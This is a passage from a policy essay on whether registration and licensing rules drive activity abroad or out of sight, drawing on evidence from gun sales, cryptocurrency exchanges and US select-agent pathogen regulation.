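Rules on new purchases should be harder to avoid than rules on guns that people already own. A buyer needs a seller's cooperation, and a dealer who breaks the rules can lose his business, while someone who already has a gun can keep it at home without needing anything further from the state.

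Massachusetts provided a test of this. The state had banned assault weapons in 1998, along with "copies or duplicates" of named models, but manufacturers got around the ban with small design changes. On July 20, 2016, the attorney general announced, without warning, that a rifle counted as a copy if its working parts were essentially the same as a banned gun's or if the two could exchange receivers (the part that houses the firing mechanism). This brought most AR-style rifles under the ban, though people who already owned one could keep it.

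Massachusetts dealers must record every sale in a state database. Balakrishna and Wilbur obtained 954,015 of these records, covering 2006 to early 2018. Three research assistants independently classified the 98 best-selling rifles, and a rifle counted as an assault weapon only if all three agreed. Balakrishna and Wilbur then used earlier sales and the number of new gun licences to predict what sales would have been without the announcement.

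In the first five days, people bought 1,349 more assault rifles than predicted, an increase of 560 percent. Over the next three weeks, sales were 58 percent below the prediction. In 2017, they were 64 to 66 percent lower than in comparable earlier periods and did not decline further during the year.

About a third of the trade thus continued openly. In an interview with Clark (2022), *Many Firearm Buyers and Sellers do not Comply with Assault Weapons Bans*, Wilbur said that buyers and sellers "directly reported their own noncompliance to the state government". The attorney general had asked for voluntary compliance and published no list of banned models, so some dealers may have thought the sales were legal. Inspection was also weak. Ryley (2022) reported in *Paper tiger* that more than half of the local police departments that answered a *Boston Globe* survey never inspected gun shops, though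 the law required it.

The fall of about two-thirds is probably an upper limit on how much the trade shrank, because dealers would not have recorded secret sales, buyers could have gone to private sellers, and some people who bought in the July rush would otherwise have bought in 2017. The estimate for 2017 is also a comparison over time with no control group. But it suggests that a rule on sales can change behaviour substantially even with little enforcement.

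Private sales are harder to regulate. Balakrishna and Wilbur describe a study of three states that extended background checks to nearly all gun sales, including private ones. The number of checks rose in Delaware but not in Colorado or Washington, where some law enforcement officials had spoken against the new rules.

### Permits to buy

Some states go further and require buyers to get a permit before buying a handgun from anyone. Researchers have studied two states that made opposite changes. Connecticut began to require permits in October 1995, with a background check and at least eight hours of safety training. Missouri repealed its permit law in August 2007.

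*Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides* (Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues, 2015) compares Connecticut with a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted mix of other states whose homicide rates had followed Connecticut's before 1995. Over the law's first ten years, the real Connecticut had 40 percent fewer gun homicides than the synthetic one. Homicides by other means showed no such gap, which is evidence against Connecticut simply having become less violent.

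*Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides* (Webster, Crifasi and Vernick, 2014) compares Missouri with other states before and after the repeal, adjusting for unemployment, policing and imprisonment. It estimates that the repeal raised the gun homicide rate by about 23 percent through 2010, with no matching change in other homicides.

Critics doubt that two states can support such large estimates. The economist John Lott accused the Connecticut researchers of cherry-picking by stopping in 2005. Their synthetic state was mostly Rhode Island, so unusual years in one small state could distort the result. In Missouri, the bill that repealed the permit law also widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence, which might itself have raised homicides. McCourt and colleagues (2020) later extended the data to 2017 and estimated a 28 percent fall in Connecticut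 and a 47 percent rise in Missouri. These changes were in the same direction as the earlier estimates but very different in size. The research organisation RAND rated the evidence on licensing and homicide as inconclusive in its 2018 review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, published before the longer study.

Missouri also provides some evidence on displacement. Before the state repealed its permit law, Missouri dealers had first sold only a little over half of the guns that police recovered and traced. A few years after the repeal, the share was around 70 percent. A larger share of crime guns had therefore come from other states under the permit law, as one would expect if some buyers were avoiding the permit. If the homicide estimates are right, the law still saved lives, because some people who were refused a gun in Missouri did not get one elsewhere.

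These studies don't show that licensing works better than registration for the same gun. A permit law also does nothing about the several hundred million guns Americans already own.

### Home-made guns

A person can avoid both the dealer and the register by making a gun. For years American companies sold kits with a nearly finished frame, the part that federal law treats as the firearm. Because the frame was unfinished, the sellers did not put serial numbers on it or check the buyer's background. In one government test, a person built a working pistol in 21 minutes from a kit they had never seen before.

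American police reported about 1,600 untraceable "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Some of that rise reflects police learning to recognise and report them. The rest is good evidence that a trade grew up outside the rules, but weaker evidence of displacement. A kit buyer counts as displaced only if he would otherwise have bought a gun through a dealer, or tried to. A hobbyist who builds a pistol in addition to his registered guns does not count. A man who could not pass a background check because of a felony conviction has found a way round the rule, though he might have bought a stolen gun instead.

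Most American states have no gun register, and federal law forbids a national one. People who bought gun kits in those states were mostly avoiding background checks and serial numbers, so the growth of home-made guns does not show that registration in particular was to blame.

New Zealand police seized two 3D-printed guns in 2022, the year before the register opened, and 87 in 2025, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2026). The timing is consistent with displacement, but 3D printers and printable designs also improved over those years, and the police were looking harder. Printed guns made up 1.3 percent of the 6,760 firearms seized in 2025, so few people seem to have responded to the register by printing guns so far, although seizures are weak evidence about guns that the police never find.

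In 2022 the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives issued a rule that treats many gun-making kits as firearms. Sellers of these kits must hold a dealer's licence, put serial numbers on the frames, keep records and run background checks. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, holding that the law allows the bureau to regulate at least some kits and unfinished frames. It left harder cases for later.

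The rule regulates the company selling the kit, which is much easier to find than a customer finishing a gun at home. It doesn't require owners to register the home-made guns they already have. Federal law also still lets people make a gun for themselves from raw metal or printed plastic, so the rule's effect depends on how many kit buyers have the skill and patience to make one without a kit.

### Amnesties

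In 2017, Australia held a three-month national amnesty that let people hand in unregistered guns, or register them if they had a licence, without being prosecuted. The authorities received more than 57,000 guns. The country's criminal intelligence agency had estimated there were about 260,000 illicit guns, so the amnesty may have reached a fifth of them. Australia made the amnesty permanent in 2021.

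An amnesty probably appeals most to people who don't want to keep a gun secret, such as a widow who finds her husband's old rifle in the attic. It offers much less to an owner who, like the laser hobbyist, fears being on the register more than the penalty for staying off it. Someone who keeps a gun for crime has even less reason to come forward, so the number of guns collected is a poor measure of how much an amnesty reduces danger.

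Illinois accidentally created something close to an amnesty. The police kept the website open after the deadline and said the law set no penalty for late registration. Another 6,200 people registered in January 2024, about a fifth as many as had registered before the deadline. But the police left enforcement to local authorities, who could still treat a late registration as invalid. Bevis, the Naperville dealer, said he wouldn't register late, because "You'd basically be saying you have an illegal weapon". A written promise not to prosecute would have removed that fear with little downside.

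Amnesties do less to encourage registration if governments renew them too often. In 2006 Canada's new Conservative government, which wanted to end the long-gun register, protected owners of unregistered rifles and shotguns from prosecution while they came into compliance. It renewed the amnesty repeatedly until it abolished the register, so an owner who expected another extension had little reason to register before the current one expired.

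## Moving abroad: cryptocurrency exchanges

A business that depends on customers has to let strangers find it, so secrecy is less useful to it than to a gun owner who keeps an unregistered rifle in a closet. But the business may be able to leave the country and keep its customers. Cryptocurrency exchanges can do this more cheaply than almost any other business.

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin is a digital token, and a network of computers keeps a shared public record of which account holds it. An exchange is a company that matches buyers and sellers of tokens, and it usually holds customers' money and tokens too. Criminals can use an exchange to turn stolen money into tokens, which they can send across borders in minutes. Thieves also target the exchanges. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, collapsed in 2014 after about 850,000 bitcoins went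 missing. Governments therefore require exchanges to register, check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Most of these schemes let the authority refuse a firm, which makes them licensing even where the law calls them registration.

### Serving customers from another country

An exchange doesn't need a branch where its customers live, because it operates through a website and an app, and its servers can be anywhere. Moving ordinary money in and out is harder, because that takes a bank or a card company. A customer in Mumbai can avoid this step at a foreign exchange by buying tokens with rupees at an Indian exchange and sending them to the foreign one, which then never handles rupees. If he wants something steadier than bitcoin, he can use stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to keep them worth a dollar each.

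A foreign exchange that wants to stay out of a country can block visitors with internet addresses from there. Customers can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Fooling the exchange is much harder if it also requires a passport.

Like New York's AI law, many cryptocurrency laws now apply based on where a company's customers are. An exchange that moves its offices abroad but keeps serving a country's residents is therefore relying on the authority being unable to enforce the law against it.

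### Did traders leave?

In *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, Feinstein and Werbach (2021) tested the common warning that strict rules send trading abroad. They examined dozens of major government actions in six jurisdictions, including the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The actions ranged from new licensing regimes and tax rulings to prosecutions for money laundering. According to their summary in The Regulatory Review, *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (2020), they measured trading using price and volume records for Bitcoin and Ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, on 56 exchanges.

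Their method, the event study, compares trading after an announcement with the amount normally expected. If exchanges in a country usually trade $100 million a day and trade $90 million a day for five days after a new rule, the cumulative abnormal volume is minus $50 million. Averaging over many events should cancel out most of the effects of unrelated news. Feinstein and Werbach measured abnormal volume on exchanges in the country that acted, and then volume and price worldwide.

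Across hundreds of versions of the model, they found no systematic sign of traders leaving or entering a country. World prices fell in some versions after bans and anti-money-laundering rules, but trading volumes did not. In a second summary, *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), they argue that this result should reassure regulators of other industries too. Traders can switch exchanges at very little cost, so if they stay put, businesses with factories and staff should be even less likely to move.

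A null result is weak support for that inference. For some of the 23 American events that Feinstein and Werbach plotted, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a complete halt in trading to more than a doubling, so a rule could have driven away half of the country's trading without the method detecting it. They acknowledge that null results support only limited conclusions, and that a few outright bans did affect trading.

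The method also mainly detects quick responses, so it would largely miss a trader who opens a foreign account over the following year or who left when the rule was still a rumour. *Global Bitcoin Markets and Local Regulations*, a study of six markets that made up 99 percent of world trading, found that local rules moved the price only briefly but discouraged local trading over the longer term.

Much trading also took place outside the data. People can trade tokens for cash directly, or swap them on decentralised exchanges, which use software instead of a company as the intermediary. Trades by an American who already used an exchange in the Seychelles did not count towards American volume before or after a new rule. Traders' behaviour also doesn't show whether firms move abroad, because an exchange can move its headquarters while its customers keep trading.

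*Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News* (2020) found that prices, transaction volumes and user numbers respond substantially to news about regulation, which seems to contradict Feinstein and Werbach. Bans and the application of securities law did the most damage, while plans for a legal framework specific to cryptocurrencies coincided with strong gains. The price findings are compatible with Feinstein and Werbach's, since a token can lose value everywhere without anyone changing exchange, but the two studies disagree about volumes.

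### A test with a comparison group

A more recent study found movement that is not visible in the totals. The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires stablecoin issuers to get authorisation. Circle got it for its coin, USDC. Tether did not apply for USDT, the largest stablecoin, so several exchanges stopped offering USDT to Europeans, with a wave of removals at the end of March 2025.

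Borri and Shakhnov (2026), in *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?*, compared four exchanges that drew more than a tenth of their web visitors from the EU with ten that drew fewer, over the 15 days before and after April 1. USDT trading on the four fell by about 20 percent relative to the ten, and USDC trading on the four did not rise significantly to replace it. Across all 14 exchanges, USDC's share of combined USDT and USDC trading rose only from 17.7 to 18.2 percent, because USDT trading was growing on the big global exchanges. The four handled only about 9 percent of all trading in the sample, so a 20 percent fall there would reduce the total by less than 2 percent.

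This is consistent with displacement but doesn't prove it. Borri and Shakhnov did not follow individual customers, so some Europeans may have given up USDT while people elsewhere traded more. The study period also includes the market turmoil after the American tariff announcement of April 2, which may have affected the two groups of exchanges differently. However, Binance also removed USDT for Europeans but is in the comparison group, which probably makes the measured effect too small. The cause was a licensing rule that removed the coin from sale. A rule that only required exchanges to register their names would have given customers less reason to go elsewhere.

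### The firms that left New York

In 2015, New York introduced the BitLicense, a licence required for any cryptocurrency business that served New Yorkers. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp put the full cost of applying at around $100,000. At least ten companies, including Kraken and Bitfinex, announced they would stop serving the state. ShapeShift, which let customers swap tokens without identifying themselves, objected mainly to the requirement to collect their personal details.

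Cryptocurrency firms left New York because of a demanding licence, though people often cite their exit as proof that registration drives firms away. Most of the firms had never had their headquarters in the state. Kraken, for instance, was based in San Francisco, so leaving meant turning away New York customers. If it did turn them away, it left one market and nothing moved out of sight.

Some firms may have kept serving New York customers while denying it. In 2018 the state attorney general's office asked exchanges how they operated. Kraken, Binance and Gate.io declined to take part, saying that they did not allow trading from New York. The office referred all three to the licensing department for possible violations. In 2019 the attorney general's office alleged that Bitfinex had kept New York traders as customers long after its announced departure. If firms did secretly keep customers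 in New York, that would be displacement, and the state's regulator would have seen less than it did before 2015, when nobody had a reason to deny having customers there.

New York had issued only about 25 licences by 2020. *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) reports that the five ordinary trading exchanges among the licence holders accounted for 0.8 percent of world transaction volume. The study also found that unregulated exchanges had a large amount of wash trading, in which someone trades with himself to make an exchange look busy, so the licensed share of real trading must have been larger than 0.8 percent. The fake trades also add noise to any research based on reported volumes.

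Licensed exchanges did not wash trade, plausibly in part because the more honest exchanges chose to apply for licenses, according to the study. If so, New York's list was a useful guide to which exchanges customers could trust, but the exchanges that most needed supervision stayed off it.

### Binance and the American register

Binance, the world's largest exchange, started in China in 2017 and moved to Japan after China banned domestic exchanges a few weeks later. In March 2018 Japan's regulator warned Binance for operating without registration, and Binance announced a move to Malta. The first move was caused by a ban, but the second was caused by a registration requirement. Malta's regulator said in 2020 that it had never licensed the company, and *The Centralization Paradox in Cryptocurrency Markets* (2023) described lingering doubt about which jurisdiction Binance was in.

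The United States gives the clearest example of a firm avoiding registration in the strict sense. Businesses that transmit money have to file a form with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury. Filing is free and the bureau does not approve or reject anyone, but the law also requires these businesses to check their customers and report suspicious transactions. Binance never filed for its main exchange, where until August 2021 people could open an account with just an email address.

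In 2019 Binance launched a separate, registered exchange for Americans and said its main one was closed to them. Prosecutors later found that staff had helped the biggest American traders disguise their locations because they paid so much in fees. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to register, and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, resigned and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

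Filing the registration form was free. By not registering, Binance avoided losing customers who would not show identification and paying to check the rest. A simple duty to register can therefore push a firm abroad if filing triggers heavier duties. Anyone could visit Binance's website, but American authorities could not see who traded there, which matters far more to a money-laundering investigator than the name of the exchange.

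Binance operated for years without a headquarters, which shows that a large firm can avoid a rule for a long time. But relocation has limits. Although Binance had no American head office, prosecutors could still bring the case because it had American customers.

### India's transaction tax

From July 2022, India required buyers or exchanges to withhold 1 percent of the value of most cryptocurrency sales for the tax office. Traders could count the money towards their annual tax bill, but they couldn't trade with it in the meantime. A trader who sold and reinvested everything each day would have had half of his money withheld after 69 sales. That April, India had also begun to tax gains at 30 percent without letting traders deduct losses.

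The Esya Centre, a New Delhi think tank, estimated that Indian exchanges lost about 81 percent of their trading volume between July and mid-October 2022. It later estimated that more than 90 percent of Indians' trading in the following year took place on foreign exchanges, most of which did not withhold the tax. Cryptocurrency prices had crashed in spring 2022, which reduced trading everywhere, and several Indian exchanges had lost access to a popular payment system. Even so, a fall this steep, together with Indians' growing use of foreign exchanges, is good evidence that customers switched to them.

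The move abroad was caused by a tax rather than by registration, since India did not require exchanges to register with its Financial Intelligence Unit until March 2023. That requirement then brought foreign firms back within regulators' reach. In December 2023 the unit sent notices to nine foreign exchanges, including Binance, and asked the government to block their websites. Apple removed several of their apps from its Indian store. KuCoin and Binance paid penalties and registered in 2024. The number of registered firms rose from 28 in December 2023 to 49, including four foreign firms, in the 2024–25 financial year.

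Binance evidently preferred filing reports with an Indian agency to losing its website and app store listing in India. This suggests that a country with a large market can make a foreign exchange register if it controls how customers reach the exchange.

### China's bans

China went furthest, closing domestic exchanges in 2017 and declaring all cryptocurrency trading illegal in September 2021, including trading through foreign exchanges that served people in China. Feinstein says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Regulation Won’t Harm Cryptocurrencies* that traders left the Chinese market after restrictions, and that people in the country could use VPNs to get around the restrictions fairly easily. He saw no effect on world prices or volumes, but Borri and Shakhnov say the 2017 ban had large effects on the whole market.

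Demand for cryptocurrency survived in China. *The Past, Present, and the Future of Cryptocurrency* (Liu, 2025) notes that the country ranked 20th in Chainalysis's 2024 index of cryptocurrency use. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that users in China had traded about $90 billion on Binance in a single month, according to the exchange's internal figures.

The best-known estimates of hidden activity in China concern mining, not exchanges. Miners earn bitcoins by running specialised computers that compete to add new transactions to Bitcoin's public record. The machines fill warehouses and use a lot of electricity, so a ban might seem easy to enforce.

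The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about 46 percent of the world's bitcoin mining power in April 2021, just before a crackdown. Its estimates were zero for July and August and 22 percent for September. Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers concluded that many miners had probably kept mining and routed their traffic through other countries until they felt safer. In November 2025, Reuters reported that China's share was about 14 percent, citing the mining data firm Hashrate Index.

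These figures come from the internet addresses of miners in a sample of mining groups, and the zero shows that such data can be very misleading. But if they are even roughly right, the ban moved perhaps half of China's mining abroad and drove much of the rest into hiding. Miners could not stay in business legally by registering, so the case is only weak evidence about the effects of registration.

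### Registers that closed weak exchanges

Japan began registering exchanges in April 2017, partly in response to the collapse of Mt. Gox. Its Financial Services Agency examined each applicant and approved the first 11 that September. It let 16 existing firms carry on while it considered their applications. One of these, Coincheck, lost tokens worth about $530 million to hackers in January 2018. The agency then inspected the waiting firms closely. Twelve of the 16 had withdrawn their applications by August, and the agency had refused another.

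Coincheck was one of the three that remained. Monex, an established stockbroker, bought it, and it completed its registration in January 2019. In 2022, four years after the regulator warned it off, Binance entered the Japanese market legally by buying a registered exchange. The number of registered exchanges has since stayed around 30.

South Korea gave exchanges until September 24, 2021 to register with its Financial Intelligence Unit. Each needed a security certificate, and those that wanted to trade tokens for won, the national currency, also needed a bank willing to provide accounts in customers' real names. Of the 66 exchanges the Financial Services Commission knew of, only 29 filed. The requirement removed the other 37, but by the commission's count the 29 that filed handled 99.9 percent of trading.

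That figure probably overstates the scheme's success a little. It dates from a few days before the deadline, after customers had had months to move their money out of exchanges that were about to close. It also leaves out foreign exchanges. In August 2022 the Korean authorities reported 16 of these to investigators for serving Koreans without registering, so some trade continued beyond regulators' reach.

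Britain's scheme was harsher on applicants. Exchanges and similar businesses have had to register with the Financial Conduct Authority under anti-money-laundering law since January 2020. By January 2023 the authority had decided 265 applications. It had registered 41 firms, or 15 percent, and rejected 29 applications as incomplete. The other 195 had been refused or withdrawn. In the year to March 2024, 87 percent of applications were refused, withdrawn or rejected as incomplete.

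A high refusal rate could mean that the authority was stopping careless firms or that it was asking too much of decent ones, and we can't tell which from the count alone. Some refused firms probably closed. Others could serve British customers from abroad, since the duty to register covered businesses operating in the United Kingdom. Blockchain.com, for instance, withdrew its application in 2022 and turned to a subsidiary in Lithuania. In 2021 the authority said it had identified 111 firms that appeared to be doing business without registration. In October 2023 Britain extended its rules on financial advertising to foreign exchanges, which made serving British customers from abroad less attractive.

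A cheap licence can have the opposite effect and fill a register with firms that do little business in the country. Estonia had issued well over a thousand licences by the end of the 2010s. After it tightened the law in 2022, nearly 400 firms lost their licences or gave them up, leaving 100 licensed firms in May 2023, according to its Financial Intelligence Unit. The unit found copied business plans in applications, and company directors who did not know that they were directors, so the authorities had learned very little about the industry from the long register.

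### Europe after the transition

MiCA replaced these national schemes in the EU with a single licence valid in every member state. Existing firms could continue under national law for a transitional period that ended no later than July 1, 2026. In its *Statement on the End of Transitional Periods under MiCA* (2026), the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, told unlicensed exchanges to finish winding down their European business by that date. Exchanges based outside the EU may serve European customers only under a narrow exception called reverse solicitation, in which the customer approaches the exchange unprompted.

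Days before the deadline, Euronews' *Neue EU-Kryptoregeln* (2026) reported that hundreds of firms might have to leave the market. Many were presumably small, as in South Korea, so the number of departures is a poor measure of how much trading will leave with them.

ESMA told customers of unlicensed firms to move their tokens either to a licensed exchange or to a self-hosted wallet, which is software that lets people hold tokens without relying on a company. Customers who chose a wallet protected themselves from a failing exchange, but no supervised firm now checks who owns their tokens. Police can still follow the tokens on the public record, though they may not know who the owner is.

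Binance is the largest test of the new regime. In June, Europe Sun's *Binance set to lose approval to serve EU customers* reported that Binance's application was about to fail and described the company as headquartered in Abu Dhabi. Binance said it had no plans to leave Europe, according to PYMNTS's *Binance Pledges to Remain in EU Following License Troubles* (2026). By October, regulators were questioning Binance about its unlicensed business in the EU (Euronews' *EU watchdogs question Binance over unlicensed European operations* (2026)). It was still not listed among the authorised firms on December 1, according to iProUP's *Europa moderniza su registro cripto* (2026).

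Binance had applied for a licence, so any displacement from Europe would result from its failure to get one, not from having to identify itself. Europe could have avoided that problem by registering every firm that filed, but it would have given up the power to keep an unsafe exchange away from European customers.

### What made a licence worth having

Access to banks was probably the largest of the benefits exchanges gained by registering (the term b in the earlier comparison of registering with hiding). In South Korea, only four of the 29 exchanges that filed by the deadline had a bank partner and could trade in won. The other 25 could trade only one token for another and attracted very little business.

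Banks elsewhere applied similar pressure, though no law required it. After Britain's regulator warned consumers about Binance in June 2021, Barclays and Santander stopped customers from sending it money. Bitfinex, which had trouble keeping bank accounts, entrusted about $850 million to a payment company in Panama and could not get it back. An exchange without a reliable bank therefore faces costs far above any registration fee. *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News* likewise takes the market's sensitivity to regulation as a sign that exchanges depend on regulated financial institutions.

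Another reason to get a licence is to attract large investors. Pension funds and asset managers often can't hand their clients' money to an unsupervised firm. Most of the American funds that launched in January 2024 to hold bitcoin for ordinary investors chose Coinbase, whose custody business has a New York charter, to look after the coins. Feinstein attributes part of Coinbase's high valuation in 2021 to investors' confidence in American regulation. Companies buying AI models might similarly insist on a registered developer.

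*How do regulatory frameworks and governance structures of cryptocurrency exchanges...* (Mathur and Li, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a database of more than 200 exchanges. Well-governed exchanges with many licences offered more products in more countries, while those in lightly regulated places such as the Seychelles restricted what they offered in major markets and faced more frequent enforcement. These results are preliminary and don't show that the licences caused the success, since a well-run exchange would find it easier both to get licences and to attract customers.

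Banks have less influence over exchanges that avoid ordinary money. Binance became the world's largest exchange within about six months of opening, while it traded only tokens for other tokens. Stablecoins made this practical, because customers could hold something worth a dollar without the exchange needing a dollar account. The European rule that led licensed exchanges to drop USDT, the most widely used stablecoin, may therefore make a licence less appealing, since traders who want USDT now have a reason to prefer unlicensed exchanges.

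## Stopping or going unlisted: pathogen research

If registration becomes too much trouble, a university microbiologist's easiest response is to study something else. Moving abroad would mean leaving behind her laboratory, her staff and usually her grant, whereas a cryptocurrency exchange can change countries and keep its customers. Working in secret would not suit her either, because her career depends on publishing. Pathogen research is therefore a good field in which to look for researchers abandoning work that requires registration, although a laboratory with no interest in publishing could work for years without appearing on any list.

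### A register that began with shipments

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, bought plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. The purchase was legal. According to Gronvall's *Improving the Select Agent Program* (2008), prosecutors had difficulty building a case against him, and Congress changed the law in response.

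The new law, passed in 1996, required the health department to list the biological agents and toxins that most threatened public health, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. Laboratories now had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, before transferring these "select agents", as they became known, to one another. But a laboratory that kept old samples in a freezer and never shipped any did not have to register.

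This gap mattered in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. Officials did not know how many American laboratories held anthrax bacteria or how many people had access to them. Even so, the incomplete register helped the investigation. The FBI combined the CDC's list of registered laboratories with inventories and with records of every anthrax transfer between 1997 and 2001. It identified 16 American laboratories that might hold the strain used in the letters and eventually confirmed that 15 did, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

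The FBI concluded that the anthrax came from an American biodefence laboratory. If so, it came from a laboratory the government already knew about, and a fuller list would probably not have prevented the attack.

Congress passed two more laws within a year. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a legitimate purpose. According to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, it also barred "restricted persons", such as fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes, from having select agents at all. The Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 required registration for possessing select agents, not just transferring them, and background checks for everyone with access to them.

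### What a laboratory must do today

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture now administer the rules jointly through the Federal Select Agent Program. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes how a scientist gets access. Her laboratory's "responsible official", who answers for its compliance, submits a request online and obtains an identifying number for her from the Justice Department. She submits a form and two fingerprint cards, which the FBI reviews. The responsible official has to pass the same check.

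The laboratory must apply for a certificate, write security and safety plans, keep records of what it holds and admit inspectors. It needs permission for each transfer and must report any theft, loss or release. The law calls this registration, but it is licensing, because the authorities can refuse to approve a laboratory or a person.

Some experiments need separate approval. Between 2006 and 2013, scientists submitted 618 proposals that might need it (Aftergood, 2015, *Science Experiments Blocked Due to Safety Risks*). The CDC decided that 91 did and turned down 60 of those. The other 527 did not need approval, which suggests that many scientists preferred to ask rather than risk a violation.

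All these duties depend on whether an agent is on the list. The list grew from 46 entries in 1996 to 79 by 2008, then shrank to 66 after a presidential order in 2010, according to *Trimming tiers*. The revision also created a top tier for the most dangerous agents. In 2004, 13 scientists asked the CDC to leave the SARS virus off the list because they feared that listing it would delay important research. Background checks alone took about 45 days.

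A list of pathogen laboratories is also a weaker safeguard than a list of guns. Gronvall points out that almost all select agents occur in nature and that living organisms multiply, so an inventory can't reliably show whether someone has taken a small amount.

### Did scientists leave the field?

Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2010) looked for the effects of the 2001 and 2002 laws in the scientific literature. They compared papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus, both select agents, from before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a disease-causing bacterium that was not on the list, as a control, because anything that affected microbiology as a whole should have shown up there too.

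The number of papers per year, the number of authors and the arrival of new authors all pointed to growth in research on anthrax and Ebola. If the laws had driven scientists away, fewer people would probably have published on these agents. More organisations joined the research networks, and they collaborated more. The work did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access to the agents, although the team had expected it to.

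They did find two signs of harm. Authors entered and left the two regulated fields faster than before, with no such change in the control, and the same amount of research money produced far fewer papers. *Pathogen Security*, a later article on the regulations, gives the averages needed to calculate the change in cost per paper.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
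|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| Control bacterium | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But papers on the unregulated control organism also became more expensive. If the same general trend affected research on all three organisms, it explains part of the increase, leaving a rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

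Even the remaining increase does not show that scientists left the field. Papers per dollar can fall because scientists write fewer papers or because they receive more money, and the government greatly increased biodefence spending after the 2001 attacks. Suppose a field produces 170 papers a year on $10 million, and later produces 300 a year on $100 million. Its papers per million dollars fall from 17 to 3 even though its output rises by about three-quarters, which can happen without anyone leaving.

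Some of the money clearly went on compliance. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that every researcher she spoke to complained about the paperwork. Some said their work took twice as long and that they had to divert research money to guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said clearance for the most secure type of laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer waited six to nine months just to begin training in a less secure one.

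But the new funding may also have paid for buildings and drug development, which produce few papers for their cost. *Pathogen Security* notes that the study did not consider what kind of research the money supported and so cannot attribute the whole increase to the regulations.

The faster turnover of authors is better evidence of exit, at least by individuals. Some researchers may have stopped because of the rules and been replaced by others. But a rush of funding could also increase turnover, by attracting scientists who publish one or two papers and leave when their grant ends. The control doesn't rule this out, because it didn't receive the same rush of biodefence money. The study also couldn't detect concealment, since people who hide their research don't publish it.

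### Working with foreigners

Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited collaboration between American and foreign authors. CMU Portugal, a partnership involving her university, also reported that the laws had restricted international collaboration. The study's detailed results were more mixed. Joint papers by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola, and declined only in anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. Some foreign institutions dropped out, while ties with others grew stronger.

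Oddly, the decline came in the work that the rules should have burdened least. American scientists may have avoided foreign partners out of general caution, or visas and funding priorities may have changed. In either case, a fall in joint papers is poor evidence that research moved abroad, because an American who moved to a foreign university and kept working with old colleagues would have produced more of them.

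Scientists who considered moving would also have found strict rules elsewhere. France adopted severe regulations backed by criminal penalties, and Canada and Singapore were comparably strict, according to *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*. Hensley said these foreign laws made her partners reluctant to share virus samples. Her laboratory had spent nine months trying to get one from a German institute that had received the body of an American soldier.

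### Destroying the samples

A laboratory can quickly leave the regulated field by destroying its samples, as Iowa State University did with its whole anthrax collection on October 11 and 12, 2001. A media report had falsely said that the anthrax that killed a man in Florida came from an Iowa laboratory, and the governor had posted highway patrol officers outside the building day and night. Guarding the collection would have cost $30,000 a month, the veterinary dean said in the Iowa State Daily's *Officials don’t regret destroying their anthrax sample* (2001). The university first checked with the FBI, which did not need the samples. The university didn't need them for its own research either, and two national repositories held similar ones.

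The university acted two weeks before the PATRIOT Act became law and months before Congress required laboratories to register what they possessed, so it was not avoiding registration. But strict security rules impose the same kind of cost as the guards did, and the case shows how readily an institution may give up an old collection when keeping it becomes expensive.

The rules led hospital and diagnostic laboratories to destroy samples. A clinical laboratory that identifies a select agent has a week to transfer or destroy it. Gronvall writes that staff too often found it easier to destroy the sample than to fill in the forms and risk prosecution for a mistake. An individual could face a fine of up to $250,000 or up to five years in prison. Observers blamed fear of prosecution for a drop in the number of samples reaching research universities, but Gronvall gives no figures.

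When laboratories destroy samples, thieves have fewer places to steal from, but science may lose a strain that nobody else has. Officials also can't easily confirm that a laboratory destroyed everything. Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, faced prison and large fines for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed, according to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*. If nobody had noticed, officials would have assumed the samples were gone.

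### The warehouse in Reedley

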